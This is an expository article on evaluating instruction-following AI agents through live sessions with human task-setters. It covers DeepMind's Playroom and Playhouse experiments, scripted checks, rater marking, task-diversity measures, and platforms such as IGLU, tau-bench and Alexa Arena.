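# Testing instruction-following agents in live sessions with people who set the tasks

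## What it means to test an agent with live people

An instruction-following agent is an AI system that acts on requests in ordinary language. It works inside an environment, such as a simulated house, a web browser, an airline's booking system or a robot's workspace, and changes things there instead of only replying in text. One way to test it is to put a person in a live session with it. The person decides what to ask for, the agent tries to do it, and somebody judges the result.

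One such session took place in the Playroom, a simulated room of toys and furniture that the AI laboratory DeepMind built for such experiments. A participant steered a virtual robot through the room with mouse and keyboard, and was prompted on screen to ask the other player to lift something. The participant looked round, saw a red toy aeroplane on the floor, and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The other player went to the magenta table, found a blue keyboard there, and lifted it.

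DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, counted this as a success. The participant presumably meant the aeroplane, but the words fit the keyboard just as well. In this recording the other player was a person. To test an agent, the group put it in that person's place and kept everything else the same. The participant still read a prompt, explored, typed an instruction and watched, then ended the session once the agent had done the task or clearly failed.

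The setter is the participant who decides what to ask, and the solver is the participant, human or agent, who carries out the instruction. An episode is one recorded session. Playroom episodes lasted at most two minutes and held about one instruction each. DeepMind later built the Playhouse, a larger simulated home. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), also from DeepMind, reports that Playhouse episodes lasted five minutes and held an average of 3.5 instructions.

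That difference affects the success rate, which is the share of instructions, or of episodes, that the judges mark as successful. An agent that carries out three of the four instructions in every episode has a success rate of 75% by instruction, but 0% by episode if an episode counts only when all its instructions succeed.

Setters also differ in how much of the task they choose. With a prompted instruction, as in the Playroom example, the setter improvises from a general direction. With a free-form instruction, the setter gets no such direction. An assigned goal leaves the setter the least choice, because the researchers write the goal and the participant pursues it in their own words. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) took its goals from τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks written for a language model to act out. The researchers removed stage directions such as an order to be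 "a mysterious person", since real people bring their own manner, but kept every objective and constraint on which success depends.

### Why a program often cannot do the judging

A program can check whether the solver succeeded at some instructions. DeepMind's group wrote six scripted probe tasks, each with a templated instruction and a program to check the result. The table gives the rules from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* and how human players scored under them.

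| Task | Instruction | What the program accepts | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | "Go near the X" | The solver comes within 1 m of the target in 30 seconds | 0.84 |
| Lift | "Lift an X" | The solver raises an X above 1 m; picking up anything else scores zero | 0.93 |
| Position | "Put an X near a Y" | Any X is within 1 m of any Y at any moment in two minutes | 0.65 |
| Colour | "What colour is the X" | The reply is on a list of allowed answers | 0.73 |
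| Existence | "Is there an X in the room" | The correct yes or no | 0.80 |
| Count | "How many X are there in the room" | The correct number, from zero to five | 0.85 |

These tasks are easy, but people failed about a third of the time at putting one thing near another. When other people watched recordings of human solvers following ordinary setters' instructions, they judged more than 90% of the episodes successful. The two sets of tasks differ, and players do make mistakes, so the programs' scoring cannot explain the whole gap. But the players got no feedback on their scores, and the group concluded that the players' sense of having finished a task did not always match the programmed definition. For example, someone who puts a ball a little over a metre from the bed may well think it is near the bed.

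The lifting rule shows how many small decisions such a program contains. It requires an object to be a metre off the ground, though most people would say that a ball at knee height has been lifted. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Playhouse agent, raises the further case of lifting a table. A sensible threshold would have to vary with the object, and a programmer would have to choose each value. The rule also gives zero to a solver who picks up the wrong toy and puts it straight back, which a setter might not mind. The positioning rule is more lenient. As written, it gives full marks to a solver who happens to carry a ball past a table on the way to somewhere else.

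Verbal answers are hard to check automatically. Asked for the colour of an object, an agent might reply "blue", "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", and if the list of allowed answers holds only "blue", the other three fail. A longer list helps, but in a room with one blue ball and one cyan ball, a program that treats the two words as equal will pass an answer that would send a person to the wrong ball. The 2021 report attributes low colour scores partly to this problem and adds that correcting the checker for the counting task could shift the score by up to 30%, with no change in the agent. It is also hard to see what the list would contain for a question like "what are you looking at right now?"

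To score the magenta table episode, a program would need a distance for "next to" and a rule for which object counts. The keyboard would pass if any object within a metre of the table counted, but the solver would fail if the rule required the aeroplane. The setter decided neither point before typing, and probably never thought about them. Nobody could have written the rule beforehand, because the setter made up the instruction on the spot.

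Tests of current language-model agents run into the same difficulty. In τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark and the predecessor of τ²-bench, the agent talks to a customer and changes records in an airline's or a shop's database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the final state of the database is identical to a single stored outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information, which a program checks by searching for fixed strings. These checks are exact and repeatable, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a customer's problem can have more than one valid resolution. It adds that a single pass mark does not distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal of something company policy forbade.

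*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a proposal for testing agents that operate a desktop computer, makes the general objection that a checker written in advance encodes its author's idea of success, which may differ from that of the person who set the task. Kovuru and Jannu have their own platform to promote, but the point also applies to the Playroom. Programs are still useful as judges because they can apply one rule to every agent at almost no cost, which no group of people can do, and for a narrow skill that rule may be good enough.

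### What each kind of test needs

The cheapest test never lets the agent act at all. Researchers record people at work, feed the agent what a person saw and heard up to each moment, and ask how probable the agent thought the person's next action was. The usual score is the prediction loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the person took at step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything observed up to then, and $\pi$ is the probability the agent gave to that action. Lower is better. The test needs recordings that the agent did not train on, and nothing else. It comes almost free during training, since agents that learn by imitation already train to reduce this quantity.

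The weakness is that the loss is an average over all steps. Players in these worlds do nothing at most steps, and each of those steps counts as much as the one grasp that decides the task. In a hypothetical episode of 1,000 steps, an agent that gives the right action a probability of 0.9 at every step has a loss of 0.105. If the probability it gives the decisive grasp drops to 0.01, the loss rises only to 0.110. That change is easy to miss, although the agent will now almost never pick the object up at that moment.

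Scripted probe tasks let the agent act, but they need an environment whose state a program can read, a template for the instruction, and somebody to write the checking rule and keep repairing it. Once those exist, runs take little effort, and DeepMind typically ran an agent through 1,000 episodes of each task to estimate its success rate. But the test covers only the kinds of request that somebody thought of and managed to program.

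Another option is to keep the human judge and drop the live setter. Raters judge recorded episodes in which they took no part. DeepMind's group made the recordings by a method called setter replay. It rebuilt the room from an old episode between two people and repeated the recorded setter's movements and words while a new agent acted freely as solver. Raters then skipped back and forth through each recording, marked it successful or unsuccessful, and marked the moment of any success. This method needs raters, a stock of human episodes, and an environment that researchers can restore to an earlier state. It does not suit tasks in which the setter has to respond, because a replayed setter cannot answer a question or hold out a hand at the right moment. The group left out the prompt "hand me" for that reason.

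Interactive evaluation means scoring an agent from live sessions in which a person, the setter, gives it instructions. The setter must be present for the whole session, and the agent must be fast enough to act in real time. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports about 2,200 five-minute episodes for each agent, or roughly 180 hours of setters' time. The benefit is that setters can react to the agent by rephrasing a request, stepping out of its way, or asking for something that no researcher had in mind.

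In a live test, a person called the setter gives the agent instructions in real time, but either the setter or someone else can judge the result. In the 2020 experiments, raters scored recordings of the live sessions later. In the 2021 experiments, the setters reported whether each interaction had succeeded. Both methods are interactive evaluation, but a setter knows what they meant by "the object next to the magenta table", while a rater has to work it out from the words and the video.

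The last kind of test replaces the setter with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person's part, usually from a written description of a customer and their goal. Zhou and colleagues separate two jobs for such a model, producing the user's side of the conversation and rating the agent afterwards. In τ-bench it does only the first, and the database check supplies the score. This kind of test needs no participants, which explains its popularity, but Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. To make the comparison, they put 451 people in the simulated customer's place, with the same agent and the same 165 tasks, and gave each person an assigned goal to pursue.

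These tests measure different things and do not always rank agents in the same order. DeepMind's group treated live sessions as the standard and used the other tests to decide which agents were worth the participants' time.

### Origins and present use

The idea of judging a machine by interacting with it is older than any of these systems. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a human examiner converses with a hidden partner and the machine does well if the examiner cannot tell it from a person. Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that took typed English instructions, moved blocks in a small simulated world and answered questions about them. SHRDLU is much the closer ancestor, because its user, like a Playroom setter, wants to know whether the right block moved rather than whether the partner seems human. Testing by interaction then remained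 mostly outside machine-learning research. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* suggests two reasons: human testers change their behaviour over time, and for decades AI systems were too primitive to be worth testing this way.

Researchers now use such tests on many kinds of agents. In customer service, people play the customer in τ-bench and τ²-bench conversations. For browser agents, *BrowserArena* (2025) recruited people to submit tasks that require clicking on websites, vote between two agents and annotate the steps each one took. Such a vote is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two agents did better on the same task, and it has become the usual verdict when people bring their own tasks. In Kovuru and Jannu's design, two agents carry out a user's request at the same time on identical desktops, and a judge watches both replays without knowing which agent is which. The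 judge may be the user or someone else, so the method falls between a live session and having a rater watch recordings. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-science platform where users upload their own data and question, read two complete analyses and choose one before learning which models wrote them. For robots, *RoboArena* (2025) had evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and surroundings and compare two control programs without knowing which was which. The Open Track of *RoboColosseum* (2026) likewise builds a ranking from pairs of physical trials.

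## How participants come up with varied tasks

When participants choose the tasks, the test covers only what they think to ask. DeepMind tried to broaden it with language games, short sessions in which a setter gets a hint about the kind of thing to ask for and makes up the rest. DeepMind also recorded pairs of people playing these games and trained its agents to imitate them.

### A language game step by step

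According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the software generates a new L-shaped room for each Playroom game, with the two longest walls measuring between 6 and 10 metres. It puts two to four pieces of furniture against the walls, adds as many as eight shelves, and scatters two to six small objects on the floor and two to six more on the furniture. The small objects come from a set of 23 toys and household items, and the furniture comes in ten kinds. The software also randomly picks from ten colours and three sizes.

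The setter then sees a cue that the solver cannot see. Its main part is a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects". In some games a modifier follows, such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter walks round the room to see what it contains, then types an instruction that fits both the cue and the room. This took 26 seconds on average, in episodes that averaged 55 seconds, so setters spent nearly half of the recorded time choosing a task.

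Exploring matters because setters can't use a prompt to lift something until they know what there is to lift. When raters judged the setters, the group counted it as a failure if a setter asked for a blue teddy bear without first looking for one, even if the room contained one.

The group used 24 base prompts and up to ten modifiers. The appendix lists 18 of the prompts. Thirteen are for actions, such as going somewhere, pushing one object with another, or putting three things in a row, and five are for questions about the room. One of the action prompts specifies only "an activity of your choice". Most modifiers suggest describing things by colour, shape or position. Others call for negation words such as "not", or quantifiers such as "most" and "none".

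The most unusual modifier forbids the words "bed", "door" and "window". The group added it when the prompt was to send the solver somewhere, presumably because setters kept choosing those three destinations.

### Free play and fixed scripts

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* explains why DeepMind's Playhouse team neither let people do as they liked nor gave them scripts. The team expected people in free play to follow their whims and settle into a few habits, which might leave out abilities the researchers cared about. It also expected their behaviour to be complicated from the start. An adult who wants a room tidied assumes the other player can recognise a book, and would seldom ask about that alone. Unsupervised play might also fill the recordings with undesirable biases. These were predictions rather than trial results, though the ban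 on beds, doors and windows suggests that the worry about habits was sound.

Scripted tasks, such as the probe tasks, cover only the requests that researchers foresee. The team thought it impossible to foresee every request that is vague or makes sense only in a particular room.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained one agent directly on the six scripted probe tasks, using the checking programs to supply the reward. The agent did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 instructions that people had made up, which the team put down to its inability to cope with the variety. A test built only from the six templates would have missed this weakness.

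Another approach is to write the instructions last. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), which describes SIMA, a DeepMind agent for commercial video games, had people play freely and then added instructions that matched what they had done. These instructions always fit their surroundings, but they cover only what players happened to do. Labelling afterwards works for training data but not for a live test, where the agent needs the instruction before it acts. The project also recorded setter–solver pairs in scenarios it selected. For SIMA's successor, the SIMA Team (2025, *SIMA 2*) used Google's Gemini model instead of people to propose tasks for the agent to practise.

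### One prompt, many instructions

The Playhouse team credited the variety in its games to the prompts, the random rooms, and differences in what people mean and how they phrase it. With a lifting prompt, the Playroom's 23 small objects and ten colours would allow only 230 instructions if every setter named just a colour and an object, as in "lift the blue car". A prompt to put one of those 230 objects on any of ten kinds of furniture, also in ten colours, allows 23,000 combinations. Any further variety has to come from the setters.

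The 162 instructions from 2022, which the team printed with their original spelling, include several requests to lift something. "Lift boat in pantry" names the object and the room. "Lift the purple item in the pantry" requires the solver to find the object by colour. For "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom", the solver must also know which toys represent flying things, and "Lift the drum and place on the blue pillow?" adds a second action. An agent that can carry out the first instruction could still fail at any of the others.

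Setters sometimes stayed close to their prompts. One typed "Bring me one or more objects from bed room?", which is the prompt with a room added. Another asked "What are you noticing at right now?", which also closely follows the prompt. The Playhouse team imagined a more inventive setter who, when prompted to ask about the existence of an object, asks whether there is a blue duck in a room without any furniture. To answer, the solver would have to search several rooms and check two conditions in each.

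The Playhouse games also included free-form instructions. One setter told the solver to use any object to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled near the clock. The team still asked participants to give free-form instructions that they judged to be similar to the prompted ones.

### How many different tasks is that?

The published figures for the two collections are large. The totals and percentages marked with an asterisk follow from the other numbers.

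| | Playroom, 2020 | Playhouse, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 610,608 | 310,075 |
| Maximum or fixed length | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Instructions per episode | about 1 | 3.98 |
| Instructions in total* | about 610,000 | about 1,234,000 |
| Unique instructions | 320,144 | 778,808 |
| Unique share* | 52% | 63% |

For the Playhouse the unique share is

$$\frac{778{,}808}{310{,}075 \times 3.98} \approx 0.63,$$

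on the assumption that the count of unique instructions covers the training and test episodes together. So a little over a third of the instructions repeated, word for word, something that a setter had already typed.

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the group went further and equated its 320,144 unique utterances with 320,144 unique tasks. But different utterances can describe the same task. "Take books and form a triangle" and "Form a triangle by using 3 books in the living room" are one task in most houses. Adding the name of a room to a question about the colour of a rack also makes a new utterance, but it calls for almost the same skill. Typing errors may add to the total too. The 2022 list includes "wardrode" and "uisng", and unless the group corrected the spelling before counting, each error produced a new "task".

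*CoTinyVLA* (2026), a report on a small robot-control model, shows how much paraphrasing can inflate a count of tasks. The 800 instructions in its training set are all distinct, but they cover only 40 tasks, because they were made from 40 originals by swapping verbs, swapping nouns and varying the politeness. The rewording was still useful. Without it, the model's score on a test of reworded instructions fell from 86.9% to 74.6%, while its scores on six other kinds of change barely moved. Paraphrases teach or test tolerance of different wording, but they don't show whether the agent can do anything new.

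The Playroom's vocabulary of about 550 words also suggests that many of the 320,144 utterances were similar, though setters could use any words they liked and probably used more than 550. The figure seems to come from the agents' vocabulary, which the group built from the 500 most common words in a sample of the recordings, plus words that the scripted probe tasks needed.

The count is also too low, because the same words can set different tasks. "Lift the ball" is easy when the ball is at the solver's feet and harder when it is out of sight round the corner of the L-shaped room. Every Playroom game had its own room, so the 610,608 episodes could be counted as that many different tasks, or as only 24 if they are grouped by prompt. For testing, a difference between two tasks matters if an agent could pass one and fail the other, which counting strings can't show.

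Unique shares are also hard to compare between collections of different sizes. Suppose people choose at random from 1,000 equally popular instructions. A sample of 100 will contain about 95 different ones, a share of 95%. A sample of 10,000 will contain practically all 1,000, so the share drops to 10%, though the people are no less inventive. The rise from the Playroom to the Playhouse is therefore more impressive than it looks, because the second collection held twice as many instructions, although the Playhouse also had more rooms to mention.

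### Other ways to measure variety

Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, audited the instructions in several robotics datasets. They distinguish variety of form (how people phrase things) from variety of content (what they ask for), and measure each in several ways. One number is not enough to describe the variety in datasets as different as these three: RT-1 consists of short, templated kitchen commands, ALFRED of written step-by-step household instructions, and SCOUT of things people said to a robot while directing it live.

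| Collection | Unique instructions | Unique share | Distinct words | Overlap between instructions | Dimensions of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 0.02% | 49 | 0.19 | 33 |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 | 0.21 | 159 |
| SCOUT | 8,795 | 39.4% | 1,631 | 0.07 | 148 |

Scores in the overlap column are based on the longest sequence of words that two instructions share in the same order, allowing gaps. Identical sentences score 1. For the last column, a language model converts each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The column shows how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation among those lists.

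ALFRED has twice SCOUT's share of unique instructions, but SCOUT's instructions overlap much less and differ more in grammar. This is probably because people directing a robot repeat short orders exactly, whereas people writing longer sentences rarely produce the same one twice, even when the sentences are similar. RT-1 and ALFRED have almost the same overlap, although ALFRED has more than 200 times as many unique instructions, so the average similarity of two instructions is a poor guide to how many kinds there are. The Playroom's 52% lies between SCOUT and ALFRED, which is not very informative by itself.

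Other measures can reveal particular gaps. Wanna and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of commands in each collection they studied contained a negation. DeepMind used modifiers to ask setters for words like "not" in at least 4% of Playroom episodes, though setters could ignore the request. Wanna and colleagues also count how many different verbs go with each object. If every instruction about a mug is to lift it, an agent can succeed without understanding "lift", and it may learn to ignore the instruction altogether.

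A word that occurs only once adds little to a test, so some researchers also measure how often each word occurs. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) borrows the h-index from the study of scientific citations. A set of instructions has an h-index of 50 if at least 50 words occur 50 or more times each, but fewer than 51 words occur 51 or more times each.

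The simplest measure of variety in task types is coverage, the share of categories on a list that occur at all. Researchers can also measure the coverage of objects and skills. For *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, DeepMind's team drew up 16 categories, similar to its list of prompts, and picked ten recorded situations for each. The team used its judgement to include both easy and hard situations, since a category of only hard tasks cannot show which of two weak agents is better. It also noted that giving equal weight to a category that is rare in ordinary sessions can make the test's results less like those of live evaluation.

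Coverage treats a category as covered whether it occurs once or ten thousand times. Entropy takes the proportions into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tasks in category $i$. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to read, because it gives the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied. For the 18 Playroom prompts with published episode counts, $2^H$ is about 13. The shortfall from 18 arises because some prompts were much commoner than others. The prompt to lift something appeared without a modifier in 49,263 episodes, and the prompt to touch one object with another in 14,544. Now imagine free play in which 83% of requests are of one kind and each of the other 17 kinds makes up 1%. Coverage is still 18 out of 18, but $2^H$ falls to about 2.6.

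Entropy depends heavily on the choice of categories. If the categories are the prompts, it measures only the researchers' schedule. To measure how inventive the setters were, one would have to sort their instructions by what the solver must do, such as search another room or handle two objects. People or a trusted model would have to label the instructions, and someone would still have to decide which differences matter.

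### How much the participant decides

Prompts are a compromise, and other designs give the participant more or less to decide. The table runs roughly from least freedom to most.

| Design | What the participant decides | What the design can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | The wording, and how to pursue the goal | How agents compare on the same task when people phrase it differently |
| Prompted instruction | The details of the task as well | How an agent does on each of a list of skills |
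| Free-form instruction | The kind of task as well | Failures on requests that the researchers had not listed |
| Request to challenge the agent | The same, with an eye to the agent's weak points | Differences between agents that look equal on ordinary tasks |
| The participant's own need | Everything, including why the task matters | Whether the agent is useful for what people actually want |

The order is not strict, because researchers can give setters a prompt and also ask them to challenge the agent. DeepMind's 2022 setters worked from 25 prompts and ten modifiers, and for some sessions the team also asked them to think of things the agent would struggle with. The 162 instructions come from those sessions. In the 2021 tests, the setters did not try to make the agent fail.

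*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a comparison in which the challenging instructions revealed a difference between two training methods that ordinary requests did not show. One agent had practised with replayed recordings of human setters, and the other with an artificial setter that imitated people. They scored about the same in live sessions, but the agent trained with the artificial setter did significantly worse on the 162 challenging instructions. The team then tested both agents on an older set of recorded situations without deliberate challenges, and they again scored about the same.

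The success rate on instructions that setters chose in the hope that the agent would fail doesn't estimate everyday performance. When setters choose freely, they tend to give weaker agents somewhat easier requests, which can inflate those agents' success rates. Comparing rates from the two designs is therefore not very informative unless the tasks are similar.

### A mixed design for voice assistants

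Researchers can also give participants different amounts of freedom within one test. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each hold one ten-minute conversation with a voice assistant running one of seven models. They assigned the model and the type of conversation at random. About 20% of the conversations were open chat, 40% had a conversational goal, and 40% required function calling, in which the assistant operates other software, for example to book a flight. The software was simulated.

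For open chat, the participant's card said only to talk about any topics of interest. The goal-oriented cards gave a situation and three to five points to discuss. One described someone who wanted to lose weight and needed a week's meals and exercises, and added that the participant was free to explore other topics. The function-calling cards were much more specific. One had the participant play Alex, who had been to a food festival and wanted the assistant to post about it with one specified hashtag, find and share a new post about the festival, then like other people's posts.

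The goals came from two sources. For the conversational ones, Gan and colleagues had a language model turn real exchanges between people and chatbots into scenarios. This produced 1,000 candidates, which a second model filtered and improved. The process excluded sensitive subjects and anything that needed specialist knowledge, pictures or outside tools, so the scenarios are not a representative sample of what people ask chatbots. For function calling, the researchers adapted 40 scenarios in eight areas from an existing benchmark. Each lists required actions, forbidden actions and an expected final state, so a program can check the outcome during the conversation.

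Each kind of conversation can expose different faults. In the function-calling sessions, an assistant might sound fluent and friendly but never book the meeting, and the program will record the failure. Open chat has no such result to check, but people can change the subject freely, and an assistant that recites lists will soon become tiresome. Of the 621 participants who expressed some dissatisfaction in written or spoken feedback, 42.8% mentioned a robotic or unnatural way of speaking and 23.7% a failure to carry out a task. The published percentages combine all three types of conversation, so they don't show how common each complaint was in each type.

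The sample is also too small to compare models on individual scenarios. Forty per cent of 776 is about 310 function-calling conversations, or roughly one for each of the seven models on each of the 40 scenarios. That is enough to compare the models' averages, but if one model fails to find a cheap flight, the reason may be the model or the one person who asked. Open chat comes to about 22 conversations per model. The overall ratings combine all three types, so a different task mix would have moved a model that chats well but handles software badly up or down.

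Gan and colleagues chose the task proportions with common uses of voice assistants in mind, but deliberately favoured structured tasks that they could evaluate. Participants earned an extra dollar for completing an assigned task, which gave them a reason to keep to the task on their card. A participant assigned a weight-loss task may have had no wish to lose weight and had little reason to check whether the meal plan would work, while someone who did want to lose weight might have rejected the plan, mentioned an allergy, or asked what to do about a bad knee. Only people who bring their own tasks, as users of the arenas for browser and data-science agents do, can judge an answer by whether it solves their problem, but researchers then no longer control which tasks the test contains.

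## How live sessions are run and recorded

A live session needs a setter, a solver, and software that connects them and saves what they do. For the Playroom recordings, DeepMind hired contractors through Google's internal data-labelling platform. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes the procedure. The organisers split the contractors at random into two equal groups and seated the groups apart, so that setters and solvers could not see each other's screens or talk outside the game. They then paired people across the groups without telling them who their partners were. Each pair swapped roles every 30 minutes, and everyone got a new partner every hour, which presumably kept pairs from developing a private shorthand.

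Each player saw the room through their own robot's camera, next to a chat box and a meter showing the time left. Only the setter saw the prompt, because from it the solver would have known most of the instruction before the setter gave it.

Setters could end a game before the two-minute limit by pressing a key. They pressed the same key whether the solver had succeeded or failed, so raters had to judge the outcome from the recording.

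In the five-minute Playhouse sessions, the setter decided when to move on to the next instruction. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports an average of 39 seconds per instruction, though a quarter took 18 seconds or less and a quarter took 49 seconds or more. A slow solver leaves time for fewer instructions, which may be why sessions between two people included slightly more instructions than sessions between a person and an agent.

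Live tests also limited the size of the agent, which had to keep up with the game at 30 steps a second. The best agent in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* was too large to run that fast, so it could not be tested live.

### Three ways to pair people and agents

DeepMind recorded sessions that paired a person with another person, with an agent, or with an agent that a second person could override. Sessions between two people provide demonstrations for agents to imitate and a baseline for comparison. According to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the improved agent of 2022 succeeded in 89% of live interactions, which was 93% of the human rate. This implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time, so the agent had little room left to improve on this test.

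A human baseline also depends on which humans take part. On a set of recorded situations that DeepMind used in 2022, the average participant scored about 73%, while experts came close to 100%. Some participants were clumsy with the controls, and some raters were strict or made mistakes.

Recordings of two people show mostly competent behaviour, so they give an agent few examples of how to recover from a mistake such as picking up the wrong toy. Recordings of a person with an agent partly fill this gap because they include the agent's own mistakes, but they go out of date as the agent improves. When the team worked on building towers, it recorded 55,000 episodes with one agent, used them to help train a better one, and then recorded another 66,000 with the new agent.

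The third pairing adds a co-pilot, a second person who watches through the agent's camera. The co-pilot's instructions were to take control of the robot when the agent clearly failed, complete the task, and hand control back. Researchers call this shared control or shared autonomy. The same recording then contains both the mistake and its correction, at the points where the agent is weakest.

While the co-pilot is in control, the software blocks the agent's movements and messages. It also feeds the co-pilot's actions to the agent as though they were the agent's own. Otherwise the agent might regain control while holding a drum it has no memory of picking up.

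Researchers have to log who controlled the robot at each moment, or the co-pilot's corrections would look like the agent's successes. DeepMind saved an identifier for this purpose, and later used the takeovers to find difficult situations for testing new agents. A takeover means only that the co-pilot thought the agent had failed. An impatient co-pilot may step in just before the agent would have corrected itself, and nobody can tell from the recording what the agent would have done.

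### Marking progress and regression

DeepMind wanted raters to show where in an episode things went well or badly. In 2020 its researchers tried asking raters to draw a curve of the player's performance over time. Drawing took too long, and different raters drew inconsistent curves, so the group settled for one mark at the moment of success.

Comparing two whole episodes was no easier, because each Playhouse episode had its own rooms, conversation and tasks. In 2022 the team instead asked raters to mark moments within a single episode. Raters scanned through the video and dialogue with the cursor and clicked wherever the solver made progress towards the setter's goal or moved away from it.

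Raters gave a positive mark when the solver completed the instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark for a clear mistake or something irrelevant to the instruction. For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", raters could give positive marks when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom, and placed the duck on the shelf. They gave negative marks for picking up something else, going into another room, or knocking things over. Raters also marked each of the solver's messages. If the setter asked for "the ball" and there were two, they counted it as progress when the solver asked "The white or the red one?"

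The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes from all three pairings, about 14 per episode or roughly four per instruction. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows one episode that six people rated, but the average was 1.2 raters, and most episodes had only one, so their marks couldn't be compared with another rater's. All marks count equally, so picking up the duck counts as much as finishing the job.

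The rules favour steps whose value is immediately obvious. If a solver has to move a chair to reach the duck, a rater might mark that step as irrelevant. The team worried that an agent trained on such marks would avoid necessary steps that looked like setbacks.

DeepMind checked raters' work by mixing in reference episodes whose correct labels it knew. In the 2022 tests on recorded situations, where raters only had to mark success or failure, their balanced accuracy was close to 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on successful episodes and accuracy on unsuccessful ones, so a rater who marked every episode a success would score 50%.

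### A building game played in turns

IGLU was a pair of competitions at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in 2021 and 2022, for agents that build structures from written instructions. Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues released the data and the software in *IDAT* (2024). The setter, or "architect", sees an assigned target made of coloured blocks and explains it to the solver, or "builder". The builder works in a Minecraft-like grid 11 blocks wide, 11 deep and 9 high.

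The release contains about 9,000 instructions and over 1,000 clarifying questions from two quite different collections. In the smaller one, people completed 127 games based on 31 target structures. A typical game took 16 minutes and 14 turns. Players did not have to be online together. A setter wrote the next step and left, and later someone else opened the saved world and either carried out the step or asked a question. Several people could work on one structure, as long as nobody played both roles. To prevent confusion about left and right, the setter stated which side they were looking from, and the software placed the solver on the same side.

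These games produced 811 instructions and 126 questions. Mohanty and colleagues found the games hard to run on a larger scale, so they simplified the job. In the larger collection, a person received a half-built structure from one of the games, built whatever they liked for a minute, and then described what they had done as an instruction. A second person either tried to follow the instruction or marked it as unclear and asked a question. Of the 8,136 instructions, 1,056 (13%) were marked as unclear.

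That percentage depends on who judges the instructions. When three people reassessed 100 of them, their agreement on which were clear was only "fair" by the usual statistical standard. The organisers also discarded instructions of fewer than five words as low quality, along with those from people who kept submitting the same instruction. The length rule makes sense for catching careless work, but it would also exclude "remove the red block", which is a good instruction in a live session.

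Neither collection came from a pair working together live. For live tests, the organisers built Greenlands, a platform on which a person instructs an agent in Minecraft. The participant enters a code that selects an agent and a task, and can then fly around to compare the target structure with what the agent has built. They type an instruction and end their turn. The agent receives the current state of the blocks and the whole chat history, and acts until it finishes or reaches a step limit. The two alternate turns until the participant declares the structure complete or impossible to fix. The participant then gets a second code, which the organisers use to find the full log.

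In each of 45 assignments, a participant played the same task with two agents in random order and chose the better one, without knowing which was which. The competition winner won 17 of its 30 games. The organisers' baseline agent had the lowest score of the three agents on the automatic test, yet it beat the competition's runner-up by nine games to six, though with so few games that may be chance. None of the agents completed the tasks, and participants complained that the agents often did not respond at all.

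### Alexa Arena

Amazon's Alexa Arena simulates offices and laboratories in which a robot can heat a bowl in a microwave, repair it with a time machine or change its colour. *Alexa Arena* (Gao, Thattai and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of dialogues and a web interface for live testing. The collection has 9,132 sessions with 46,563 instructions, all written by people who were not directing a robot.

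A program first generated 3,044 tasks. A second program, which had access to the full state of the simulation, computed how the robot should do each one. Three annotators per task watched a video of the result and wrote instructions for each highlighted part, as if telling a "smart robot" what to do. In a second stage, annotators read an instruction, imagined they were controlling the robot, and either picked a question such as "where is the bowl?" from a list or typed their own. They then watched the robot carry out the instruction and answered their own question.

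Additional annotators rejected 20.3% of the first 3,000 sessions and corrected 35.7% of the instructions, some for grammar and some because they did not match what the robot did. Amazon then picked about 300 reliable workers for the remaining sessions.

The live interface is a web page with a chat box, streaming video from the robot's camera, a small map, and a list of the mission's goals. The robot can highlight an object to confirm it is the right one. Unlike a Playroom setter, the user has no body in the simulation and sees only what the robot sees. The goals are again assigned. A program checks whether the user and robot completed the mission, and the user then rates the experience from 1 to 5.

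Ten university teams entered agents in a four-week live test. They could update their agents during the first three weeks, and the fourth week used missions that were new to the agents. The table compares five teams' success rates on the written dialogues with their rates in the last two weeks of the live test.

| Team | Written dialogues | Live, week 3 | Live, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlugJARVIS | 3.7% | 49.6% | 55.6% |
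| ScottyBot | 8.4% | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| EMMA | 30.6% | 57.6% | 56.1% |
| SEAGULL | 31.0% | 51.7% | 37.9% |
| GauchoAI | 36.5% | 64.4% | 66.7% |

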